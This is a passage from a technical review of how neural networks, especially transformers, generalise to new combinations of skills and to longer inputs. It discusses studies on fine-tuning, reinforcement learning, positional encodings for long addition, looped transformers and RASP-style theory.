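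| One or two | 25% | 5% | 37% | 17% |
| One, two or three | 37% | 9% | 49% | 26% |

After fine-tuning on single skills (second row), Llama's score on one skill at a time rose from 46% to 87%, but it could combine three skills hardly any better than before. Training on combinations helped, even though the test combinations used different skills and sometimes more of them. On combinations of five skills, Mistral's score rose from 1% to 13%, while Llama's reached only 2%.

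Training texts that combined more skills also improved performance more per example. Llama scored 11% at combining four skills from the full list after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills. It scored 1% after training on around 10,000 texts that had only one or two skills.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining. The results fit that conclusion, but some of the improvement may come from learning this particular exercise of packing several devices into very few sentences. The 48 skills also seem to have been easier to combine than the 53 used for training, since Llama scored 37% when combining three of the 48 and only 24% when combining three of the 53. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the answers, which could have favoured the fine-tuned models, but grading by Claude 3 Opus showed the same trend. Zhao and colleagues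 did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds because of the cost.

The fine-tuned models also did not reach the 11% threshold on the 48 skills. Even with about 1,000 four-skill texts added to their training, they scored 5% and 2% on sets of five uncommon skills. The pretraining text might therefore have contained the combinations they got right. But the original models had the same pretraining and scored zero, so fine-tuning at least brought out an ability that the original models hadn't shown.

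### Imitation and reward

Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers token by token. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, often produces better results on new combinations. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on invented functions that transform strings. If *f* reverses a string and *g* moves its first letter to the end, then *f*(abcd) is dcba and *g*(*f*(abcd)) is cbad. The model first learned what each function does, then practised nested functions, with a reward for correct answers.

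After this practice, the model could solve nestings it had never trained on, including ones with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual skills. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate answers from the same data, it gained neither ability. Such tests prevent a model from reading the rules off the prompt. For example, the prompts in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a later study that reuses 24 of the functions, give only the functions' names and the string, never the definitions.

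*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a very small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model reached 10.46% accuracy on the paper's zero-shot test after learning to imitate solutions to combined problems, and 36.93% after learning the separate skills first and then practising combinations with rewards.

Fu and Liu attribute the advantage of rewards over imitation to what each method optimises. Imitation training adjusts one token at a time, so a model can do well by reproducing fragments that are common in the training answers. A reward depends on the whole answer, so a model gets no reward for a familiar fragment in the wrong place. Their imitation-trained models often fell back on combinations that were common in training, which Fu and Liu detected by counting how often each run of three tokens in a wrong answer appeared in the training data.

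But their results suggest that the models learned less from the reward than it appears. The table shows accuracy on SCAN's length split when a model could give one, five or ten answers and was scored as correct if any of them was right.

| Training | One answer | Five answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Reward for a fully correct answer | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
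| Reward with partial credit | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The difference almost disappears when each model gives ten answers. The imitating model could already produce nearly as many of the correct answers but ranked them below familiar wrong ones, and reinforcement learning mostly changed the ranking.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes build a procedure that the model almost never used before, though in other cases it only makes an existing one more likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer trained from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, so the researchers knew everything in its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning let it solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first but then stopped helping.

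### Practising the parts is usually not enough

Experiments in *OMEGA* (2025) seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues' findings. *OMEGA* used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill, but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. The results differ largely because *OMEGA* rewarded its models only for using the separate skills, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded theirs for solving nested functions.

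*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of the language model Qwen3-4B, one trained on single-step problems and the other on combined problems, for the same number of training steps. The problems involved lists and other ways of storing data. A single-step problem might give the list [1, 2, 3] and ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero. A combined problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

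The model trained on single steps got better at them but showed little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on sequences produced a model that improved on sequences and was about as good as the first at single steps. The second model's extra practice, from sequences containing more operations than single-step problems, doesn't explain this result, because the first model was just as good at the individual operations.

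He and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that errors compound. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. The second is that earlier steps can produce lists unlike those in the single-step training problems, so the model has to apply even well-practised operations to unfamiliar input. The gap was largest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge. On this type of problem, every model was nearly perfect on single steps, but the one trained only on single steps fell almost to zero on longer combined problems.

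Rewarding combinations doesn't always work either. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of three to five small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if the model had first imitated some two-part chains. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could solve the parts separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

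A likely reason is that a reward can strengthen only what the model sometimes gets right. Fu and Liu's method samples eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight are wrong, they all earn nothing, so none beats the average. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will get at least one of the eight right on only 0.8% of problems, whereas a model that succeeds once in ten will do so on 57%. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on strings that had to pass through four functions. Training the model to imitate some combinations first raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training as the failed attempt.

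This might also explain why Yuan and colleagues' results differ from those in *Select and Improve*. A model that knows two functions well may sometimes nest them correctly by luck, but it will rarely solve a chain of three to five algebra problems that way. No experiment here tested this explanation on both tasks.

Whether a model can combine skills depends on how they fit together as well as how many there are. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They remained less reliable on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), than on others of the same depth. Skills may be easier to combine in programming than in mathematics. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025),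 models learned to combine skills when writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. The paper attributes the contrast with *OMEGA* to the kind of combination required, since a program can join two existing modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

### More combinations or more examples of each?

In SCAN, adding more verbs to the training data helped networks use "jump" in new commands. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in image generation, where the researchers could vary coverage without changing the amount of data. They trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step, to draw simple objects with a requested colour and shape.

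Four shapes and eight colours make 32 combinations. A budget of 10,000 images can cover eight of them with 1,250 images each, or 24 with about 417 each. Covering 24 worked much better, and the models then drew all eight missing combinations correctly. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve results.

Sethi and colleagues also varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time. They found that accuracy depended on the average number of colours each shape appeared in, so the percentage alone doesn't predict success.

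| Colours per shape in training | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 40% |
| 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

At 25% coverage, each shape appears in two colours if there are eight in total, and in four if there are 16. A larger set of possibilities can therefore need lower coverage. This is plausibly because a network that sees a shape in only two colours could tie the shape to those colours, while seeing it in six gives the network more evidence that shape and colour vary separately.

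The models' accuracy on most other pairs of properties also improved with coverage. When they had to place objects of a given size at a given position, their accuracy on size rose from 46.3% at 25% coverage to 99.7% at 75%. The exception was shape combined with the number of objects. At 75% coverage, the models got the shape right only 10% of the time, and in most of their images the objects touched and merged.

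High coverage didn't help much with values outside the training range. The same models were almost perfect on new pairs of familiar sizes and positions, but they got the size right only 21.8% of the time when it was smaller or larger than any in training. Unfamiliar positions disrupted size even more, and the models then got familiar sizes right only 8.9% of the time.

Larger networks may learn to combine parts without any special design. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard networks generalised to new combinations when the researchers increased both the data and the network's size, as long as training covered enough of the possible tasks. They also proved that a simple network can approximate a broad class of such tasks with neurons that increase only in proportion to the number of parts. If each task combines three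 parts, going from 20 parts to 40 raises the number of tasks from 1,140 to 9,880 but only about doubles the number of neurons needed. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

Sethi and colleagues found that a larger network helped on only some tests. Their network with about 306 million weights did better than their standard one, with roughly 22 million, on unfamiliar numbers of objects and unfamiliar positions, but no better on unfamiliar object sizes or rotations. This is consistent with Redhardt and colleagues' result, which concerns new combinations of parts that training covered, because those tests required values outside the training range.

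### Red squares and right angles

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied what has to be true inside the network, rather than in the data, for it to generalise to new combinations. They considered models that turn an image into a vector, with a separate linear classifier to identify each concept, such as colour or shape, from that vector. A linear classifier for two options chooses between them by which side of a straight boundary the vector is on.

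Uselis and colleagues set three requirements for the classifiers. They must be able to tell every combination apart, work on all combinations after training on only some, and make the same predictions whichever permitted set of combinations they trained on. For concepts with two values and standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that a model can meet all three requirements only if the vector for an image is a sum of one part for each concept and the directions in which different concepts change are at right angles, or orthogonal.

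Two ways of representing four images show why the angle matters.

| Image | Right angles | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Red square | (2, 1) | (3.5, 1) |

Both schemes are linear. Changing blue to red always adds (2, 0), and changing a circle to a square always adds (0, 1) in the first scheme and (1.5, 1) in the slanted one. Suppose the colour classifier trains on every image except the red circle. Standard training eventually places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. In the first scheme, the boundary lies where the first number is 1, so the classifier correctly labels the red circle, whose first number is 2, as red. In the slanted scheme, the nearest red and blue examples are the two squares, and the boundary lies halfway between them, where the first number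 is 2.5. The red circle's first number is still 2, so the classifier labels it blue.

If the red square is missing instead, the slanted scheme happens to give the right answer. Its success therefore depends on which images were in the training set, while the scheme with right angles works with any three of the four images.

Existing vision models partly fit this description. Uselis and colleagues examined several families, including CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and measured how much of the variation in the vectors a sum of separate parts could explain. The models scored 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts were also close to right angles, with an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 is a right angle. After their classifiers had trained on 10% of the possible combinations, models with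 higher scores recognised more of the unseen ones. This correlation across models doesn't establish that the linear structure caused the better results.

The word "requires" in the title also depends on the third requirement, which is stricter than most users need because a model could violate it and still classify nearly every combination correctly. A plain sum of concepts can't record which properties belong together, just as adding John's and Mary's vectors without their roles lost the information about who loves whom. A network needs something more, such as binding vectors, to tell a red square beside a blue circle from a blue square beside a red circle.

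### When adding the parts gives the wrong answer

Even if a network represents the parts separately, it may not be able to learn what to do with them. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed this with kernel models, which keep their internal representation fixed and learn only how to weight it. For an input with two parts, *x* and *y*, such a model's output has the form

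*f*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*) + *c*(*x*, *y*)

The first two terms, *g*(*x*) and *h*(*y*), are values for the separate parts. The third is a value for the exact pair and is available only if that pair occurred in training. For a new pair, the model can only add the first two terms. With more than two parts, it adds a value for every smaller combination that occurred in training.

This works when the right answer is itself a sum. It fails when the model has to work out which things belong together. Suppose A, B and C form one group, and D, E and F another. Training shows that A goes with B, B with C, D with E and E with F, and that B does not go with E. People can then infer that A goes with C and D with F, but that A does not go with F or D with C. Let a positive output mean "same group" and a negative one "different groups". For these four new pairs, the formula gives

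*f*(A, C) + *f*(D, F) = *g*(A) + *h*(C) + *g*(D) + *h*(F) = *f*(A, F) + *f*(D, C)

The left side should be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, no matter how long it trains on the others.

Kernel models can also fail on tasks that they could solve in principle. Suppose a model has to add the values of two switches, each set to −1 or +1. It trains on three of the four combinations and is tested on the fourth, +1 and +1, where the answer is 2. Kernel regression without added constraints picks the smallest weights that fit the examples. If the model has only a weight for each position of each switch, it outputs exactly 2. If it also has an equally scaled weight for each combination, it outputs 4/7, or about 0.57, because the combination weights account for part of the training answers and the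 new combination's weight was never trained. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this memorisation leak. They also describe shortcut bias, in which uneven training data lead the model to rely on a misleading part of the input.

The theory strictly applies only to models with fixed representations, and the limit might not hold for a network that changes its representation during training. But Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory matched the behaviour of several kinds of deep image network on similar tasks, so the failures also occur outside the simplified model.

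### Information that the network doesn't use

Redhardt and colleagues found that when their networks succeeded on new combinations, a linear classifier could identify the parts of the task from the networks' internal activity. But finding the parts in a network's activity doesn't show that the network can combine them. The clearest evidence is Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer, described earlier, which failed on new combinations of factors even though the researchers could decode those factors from its activity.

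*When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (2024) used tasks that each mixed a few shared modules into a small function. A code recorded which modules each task used, but the transformer never received it. The transformer had to work out the task from example inputs and outputs, then predict the output for another input. Training left out some combinations of modules, although each module appeared in other tasks.

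The transformer was large enough in principle to solve all the tasks, so its size doesn't explain why it failed on the missing combinations. It had apparently learned to get from examples to answers without relying on the code in a general way. That would explain why it succeeded only with the addition of a second network that had to carry out the task from the code.

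## Do transformers apply a learned rule to longer inputs?

Column addition repeats one step: add two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and move one column to the left. Someone who knows the step can add numbers of any length, so addition is a natural test of length generalisation. Researchers can also generate as many sums as they like and check every answer.

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned the pretrained language model T5 on addition. They labelled each digit with its place value, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". The models were almost perfectly accurate on sums of the lengths they trained on. But after training on sums of up to 15 digits, versions with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters all scored zero on 20-digit sums.

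Training on longer sums helped some models. After training on sums of up to 50 digits, the largest model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right, while the 220-million-parameter model got 86.2% and the 770-million-parameter model only 44.2%. On one 60-digit sum, a 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits wrote the place labels in order from 10e60 to 10e38, then skipped ten digits to 10e27 and continued correctly to the end.

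Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested much larger models on two other tasks. The first, parity, is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The second is to track true and false values through a short program. They fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion weights, on strings of 10 to 21 bits and programs of 3 to 8 lines. Models of every size failed in much the same way on longer inputs.

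### Why longer inputs cause errors

An input longer than any in the training data has positions that did not occur in training. If a model learns a separate vector for each position and its longest training input had 49 tokens, it has no vector for position 50. The original transformer instead calculated its position vectors with sine and cosine formulas, which give a vector for any position, but the network still hasn't been trained to use the later ones. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained such a model on 512-token inputs. Its predictions got worse once inputs exceeded that length by more than about 50 tokens.

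Relative encodings record the distance between tokens instead, but longer sums also require the network to match digits at new distances. Suppose a sum has two *n*-digit numbers, written with the units first and one token per character. Each digit of the answer then comes *n* + 1 tokens after the matching digit of the second number and 2*n* + 2 tokens after the matching digit of the first. These distances are 16 and 32 for 15-digit numbers, but 21 and 42 for 20-digit numbers. A 15-digit sum does contain tokens 42 apart, but the network never has to match them. As expected, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that models trained on 10-digit sums often added a neighbouring digit instead of the right one when the numbers had 11 digits.

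Attention also spreads over more tokens as the input grows. A transformer gives each token a score, raises *e* to the power of that score, and divides by the total for all tokens. If the relevant token scores 5 and the other *n* − 1 tokens score 0, the relevant token's share of attention is *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *n* − 1).

| Tokens in the input | Attention to the needed token | Score needed to keep it at 89% |
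|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 60% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 11.3 |

The needed token still gets 148 times as much attention as any other, but its share of the total shrinks as the input gets longer. This probably doesn't explain the failure at 20 digits. In the plain format, a 15-digit sum takes about 48 tokens and a 20-digit sum about 63, so the share falls only from 76% to 71%. The effect matters more when the input becomes many times longer.

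A network may also have learned a shortcut that works only at short lengths. Anil and colleagues tested this with a model that had to say whether a string contained an even or odd number of 1s. All the strings had 30 bits, so no position was new, but the training strings contained only 10 to 20 1s. The model was always right within that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues suggest that it counted all the 1s at once and converted the total into an answer, instead of going through the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. If so, what it learned about strings with twenty 1s would not help it with twenty-one.

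### Distance penalties and no encoding at all

Press and colleagues proposed ALiBi, which drops the position vectors and subtracts a penalty from each attention score. The penalty is the distance to the token multiplied by a fixed slope. Very distant tokens therefore receive almost no attention, so adding more of them changes little. In the example above, with a slope of 1/2, a needed token two places back keeps 96% of the attention regardless of input length.

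A needed token 21 places back, as in a 20-digit sum, receives only 0.2% of the attention. ALiBi partly avoids this by giving each attention head its own slope. With eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256, and at the gentlest slope the same token receives about 35% even in a very long input.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model that used ALiBi was trained on 1,024-token passages but predicted 2,048-token passages as well as an older design trained at that length. Its performance peaked at about twice the training length and remained strong at 10,000 tokens. However, the nearest words are often the best guide to the next one, so a model can predict ordinary text well while making little use of distant words. Addition, by contrast, depends on particular digits that may be far away.

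Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared positional encodings on ten tasks, including addition, sorting and SCAN. For the eight tasks that they generated themselves, they trained models on inputs of length up to 20 and tested them on lengths up to 40. The best explicit encoding was T5's, which treats all distances beyond a certain point alike, but a transformer with no positional encoding matched or beat it. ALiBi ranked in the middle. Absolute positions did poorly, and so did rotary encoding, which is common in current language models and rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position.

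Such a transformer can work out positions because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a marker at the start carries the value 1 and every other token carries 0, a token at position *t* that attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens gets their average, 1/*t*. But *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that this signal is weak. The values for positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, and those for positions 1,000 and 1,001 by only about a millionth. The paper also notes that the comparison put absolute encodings at a disadvantage, because training never used the higher positions.

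*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) calls an extension from length 20 to 40 or so "extremely weak". To extend further, it proposes multiplying the attention scores by a scaling factor, either one for the whole network or one for each head. In the earlier example, a factor of about 1.8 would bring the needed token's share of attention at 1,000 tokens back to 89%.

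### Lining up the digits

Zhou and colleagues made the matching digits easier to find by putting the same letter before digits in the same column, so 42 + 39 = 81 became "a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1". They also wrote the numbers with the units first, used a more flexible relative position encoding called FIRE, and drew the position numbers at random from a wide range during training.

Their best run, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. A network without positional encoding, given the same letters, did visibly worse beyond 60 digits, so Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking does not hold for every set-up. How well the networks handled longer sums also depended heavily on the length of the sums in training.

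| Longest sums in training | Longest sums solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits, the longest tested |

Network size again mattered less. A network with 5 million weights, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than a network with 268 million weights.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, build the alignment of digits into the position encoding. Their Abacus embeddings restart the position count at the beginning of each number. The table shows 47 + 85 = 132 with the units first.

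| Token | 7 | 4 | + | 5 | 8 | = | 2 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Digits that belong in the same column now have the same position number. During training, the count starts at a random number from 1 to 100, so a 20-digit number might use positions 1 to 20 in one batch of examples and 83 to 102 in another. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the networks reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums and could solve sums of up to 120 digits.

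That limit is roughly what the method allows, because a count that starts at 100 and runs for 20 digits ends near 120. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that Abacus can't go beyond the positions it has trained on, though training with a wider range of starting numbers would raise the limit. Long sums are therefore less new to the network than they look, since it has already trained on their position numbers. Still, it never saw a sum with more than about 20 columns, and it could add across 100. It seems to have learned a rule for adding columns and to have mainly lacked a reliable way to find them. The researchers supplied a way to find them, much as Lake and Baroni chose which words could swap meanings.

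Abacus was less useful when alignment wasn't the main difficulty. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. In tests with numbers of up to 30 digits, Abacus scored 68.6% and FIRE 55.3%. When the lists had up to 30 numbers instead, Abacus scored 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%.

### The same training can give different results

Zhou and colleagues' figure of more than 98% comes from the best of ten runs, which used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten runs added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly. On longer numbers, according to McLeish and colleagues, the best run was near perfect at 100 digits, while the worst scored 0% at 90.

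The order of the training examples mattered too. When Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders, only some starting weights did well in almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell within a single run while accuracy on short sums stayed near perfect. Stronger weight decay made success only slightly more likely. Nogueira and colleagues had seen similar instability in 2021, when changing only the seed used to generate their training data moved accuracy on longer sums by 20 to 40 percentage points.

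The best of ten runs shows what a transformer can learn, but not what the next training run will produce. McLeish and colleagues' averages are better evidence of reliability, although they cover only three runs. Because runs vary, a developer can't tell from a model's results on short inputs whether it will work at a longer length, and has to test it at that length.

Accuracy drops at long lengths partly because errors compound, as He and colleagues suggested for long sequences of operations. One wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues excluded two runs that failed almost completely and found that more than 90% of the wrong answers in the other runs had just one wrong digit. Those networks had learned nearly the right procedure, but the two excluded ones evidently had not.

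### Repeating the same layers

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, however many steps a problem needs. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, so it can do more computation on a longer problem without more weights. McLeish and colleagues trained both kinds on sums of up to 40 digits. A single layer repeated 16 times generalised better to longer sums than 16 separate layers did, with about a tenth of the weights. This was true with FIRE positional encodings and with none. With Abacus, the best arrangement was eight layers applied twice, which made half as many errors on longer sums as 16 separate layers.

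In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) investigated what such networks do internally. Instead of addition, they mainly used a task in which the network starts with one item and follows a list of relations, each of which maps every item to another. The networks trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, or 11 steps, and learned only from the final answer.

In the first of two designs that Liang and colleagues studied, the network repeats its layers once for each input token. On each pass, it attends to the next relation and keeps the current item at the end of the input. On inputs of 15 tokens, the researchers could read the correct intermediate item from that place every time. When they replaced that item with one from another problem, the network usually applied the next relation to the new item, even at steps beyond those in training. This is strong evidence that the network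 had learned a reusable step.

The network failed on much longer inputs because its stored information deteriorated, but it could still apply the rule when given a sound starting state. At length 30, it got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. This rose to 83.6% when the researchers replaced its stored state with the one from a 20-token version of the same problem.

The second design chooses the number of passes separately from the input length and moves intermediate items along the sequence. On problems with 29 steps, the probability it gave to the correct item fell from 98% at step 5 to 71% at step 16. After extra passes, an item could also remain readable but no longer be useful for the next step. The researchers could still identify one early item in 96.9% of cases, but the network's score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. More passes did not reliably correct errors in either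 looped design.

A transformer can answer correctly on longer inputs without following every step. In another task, the network repeatedly multiplies a number by a given multiplier, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that fixed number is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5, the network can ignore all the earlier steps, because any number *s* they produce leads to 5 × (10*s* + 1) + 1 = 50*s* + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6.

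No such shortcut exists when the fixed number is prime and the multipliers aren't multiples of it. The first design generalised to longer inputs for all five non-prime numbers that Liang and colleagues tried, but for only one of the three primes. When the fixed number was 50, it often gave the right answer even though the early intermediate results were hard to find in its activity. A shortcut can therefore work at new lengths too, so a good score on longer inputs doesn't prove that the network learned the intended procedure. These were very small networks with three layers to repeat, and larger ones may behave differently.

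### Learning length from a related task

A network may not need long examples of a task to handle longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 16 digits and on two related tasks of up to 32 digits. One task was to add each column without carrying, and the other was to mark the columns that receive a carry. For 47 + 85, with the units first, the sum without carrying is 2 2 0, the carry marks are 0 1 1, and the full sum is 2 3 1.

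Networks trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. When training included the two extra tasks, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, but accuracy on longer sums stayed low.

The extra tasks gave the network nearly everything it needed, because adding their two answers column by column and keeping only the last digit always gives the full sum. But training on long subtraction problems also helped the network add longer numbers, even though the sum can't be read off their answers in this way. Tasks on strings and mazes helped one another too. Copying the first of two long numbers, in the same format as addition, did not help, so practice with longer inputs was not enough by itself. The tasks also had to share some computation. Measurements of the attention heads mostly supported this. When the network succeeded at longer addition, it tended to rely on the same heads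 for addition and the extra task.

Transfer was strongest when the longest inputs for the extra tasks were no more than about twice as long as those for the main task. It also varied between runs that differed only in their starting weights. Rotary encoding transferred better than no positional encoding, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues had ranked the two the other way round. So the best encoding for a network that learns one task may be a poor choice for one that learns many.

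Cai and colleagues also tested whether ordinary pretraining can act as the related task. They took published copies of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million weights, from different stages of its training and fine-tuned them on short sums and small mazes. The model could do hardly any units-first addition before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining generalised better to longer sums and larger mazes.

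This suggests that a behaviour learned from short examples may extend further in a pretrained model, because the model has already learned related skills from long texts. But later copies of SmolLM were probably better in many ways, so the result doesn't identify which skills helped. Pretraining didn't enable Anil and colleagues' models to generalise to longer inputs on parity, even at 64 billion weights, perhaps because little ordinary text resembles that task. For most fine-tuned behaviours, nobody knows which pretrained skills they use, or at what text lengths the model learned those skills.

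## Can theory predict which rules extend to longer inputs?

Small transformers have learned to add 100-digit numbers after training on much shorter sums. Yet Anil and colleagues' far larger models could not extend parity to longer strings, though it only requires telling whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. So we can't reliably predict whether a transformer will extend a rule from how difficult the rule looks to people. Researchers have tried to predict this better by writing each rule as a program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer. A rule with a short program should be easier for a transformer to learn in a form that works at every length.

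### The RASP-L conjecture

Gail Weiss and colleagues published the first such language, RASP, in 2021. A RASP program turns a sequence into another of the same length. It can change each token separately. It also has one operation modelled on attention, in which each position selects the earlier positions that meet a condition and averages their values. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

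Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, narrowed RASP to a version they called RASP-L, for "learnable". (A different Zhou led the work on 100-digit sums.) A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step from one position to the next, but it can't do other arithmetic with them, such as halving a position to find the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out because they thought position vectors that support such arithmetic on 20 tokens probably wouldn't support it on 50.

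Zhou et al. (2023) conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a rule to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to carry out the rule at every length, the rule must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs. They suggested that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. They offered the conjecture as a way to predict results, not as a claim about what the weights contain.

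Copying shows why positions matter. If every token in a string is different, a program can find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and copy whatever came next. If the string contains only two kinds of token, the latest token occurs in many places, so the program has to calculate where it is in the original. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly when every token was different, but failed to copy longer strings when tokens repeated.

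Other tasks followed the same pattern. Counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol and sorting all have short RASP-L programs, and transformers extended all three to longer inputs. Parity and ordinary addition have no short RASP-L programs, and transformers did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. The variety of the training data also mattered, since transformers did not extend counting at all when every training sequence had the same length.

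The best evidence came from changing a task to shorten the program it requires. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits in addition problems, which removed the need for arithmetic on positions, and tested networks on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries (381 + 619 is a three-digit example). When networks wrote the answer from the units upwards, most runs reached perfect accuracy once training included sums of more than 40 digits. Networks that wrote the highest digit first, which requires a much longer program, failed. These networks also succeeded after training on more sums with long carries, which is consistent with the condition about varied data.

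To apply the conjecture to a task, someone has to find a short program for it, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The conjecture also doesn't specify how short the program must be. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task easy to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random starting weights would mix many computations together chaotically, at least until one of them began to improve the model's performance.

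### A program for majority

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Xinting Huang and colleagues, replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a language based on counting that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. At each position, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true and false values with "and" and "not".

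Majority is the task of deciding whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s. Its C-RASP program has three lines:

1. ones(*i*) = the number of 1s up to position *i*
2. zeros(*i*) = the number of 0s up to position *i*
3. answer(*i*) = ones(*i*) ≥ zeros(*i*)

The program gives its verdict at the last position. On the string 01100, it produces these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
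| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| answer | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

A transformer can carry out this program in one layer. One attention head that attends equally to every token so far can compute the share of 1s, here 2/5, and another can compute the share of 0s, 3/5. Comparing the shares gives the same answer as comparing the counts, whatever the input's length.

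A program can also count the results of earlier comparisons. To check that brackets are properly nested, it counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. There must be no such positions, and the two bracket totals must be equal at the end. Because the second step depends on counts from the first, the program has a depth of two, which corresponds to two transformer layers. Li and colleagues' one-layer networks failed to learn the nesting rule, which fits this analysis.

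### Why parity has no program

A C-RASP program can count the 1s in a string, but it has no operation for testing whether a count is even. Huang and colleagues proved that no combination of the available operations can perform this test.

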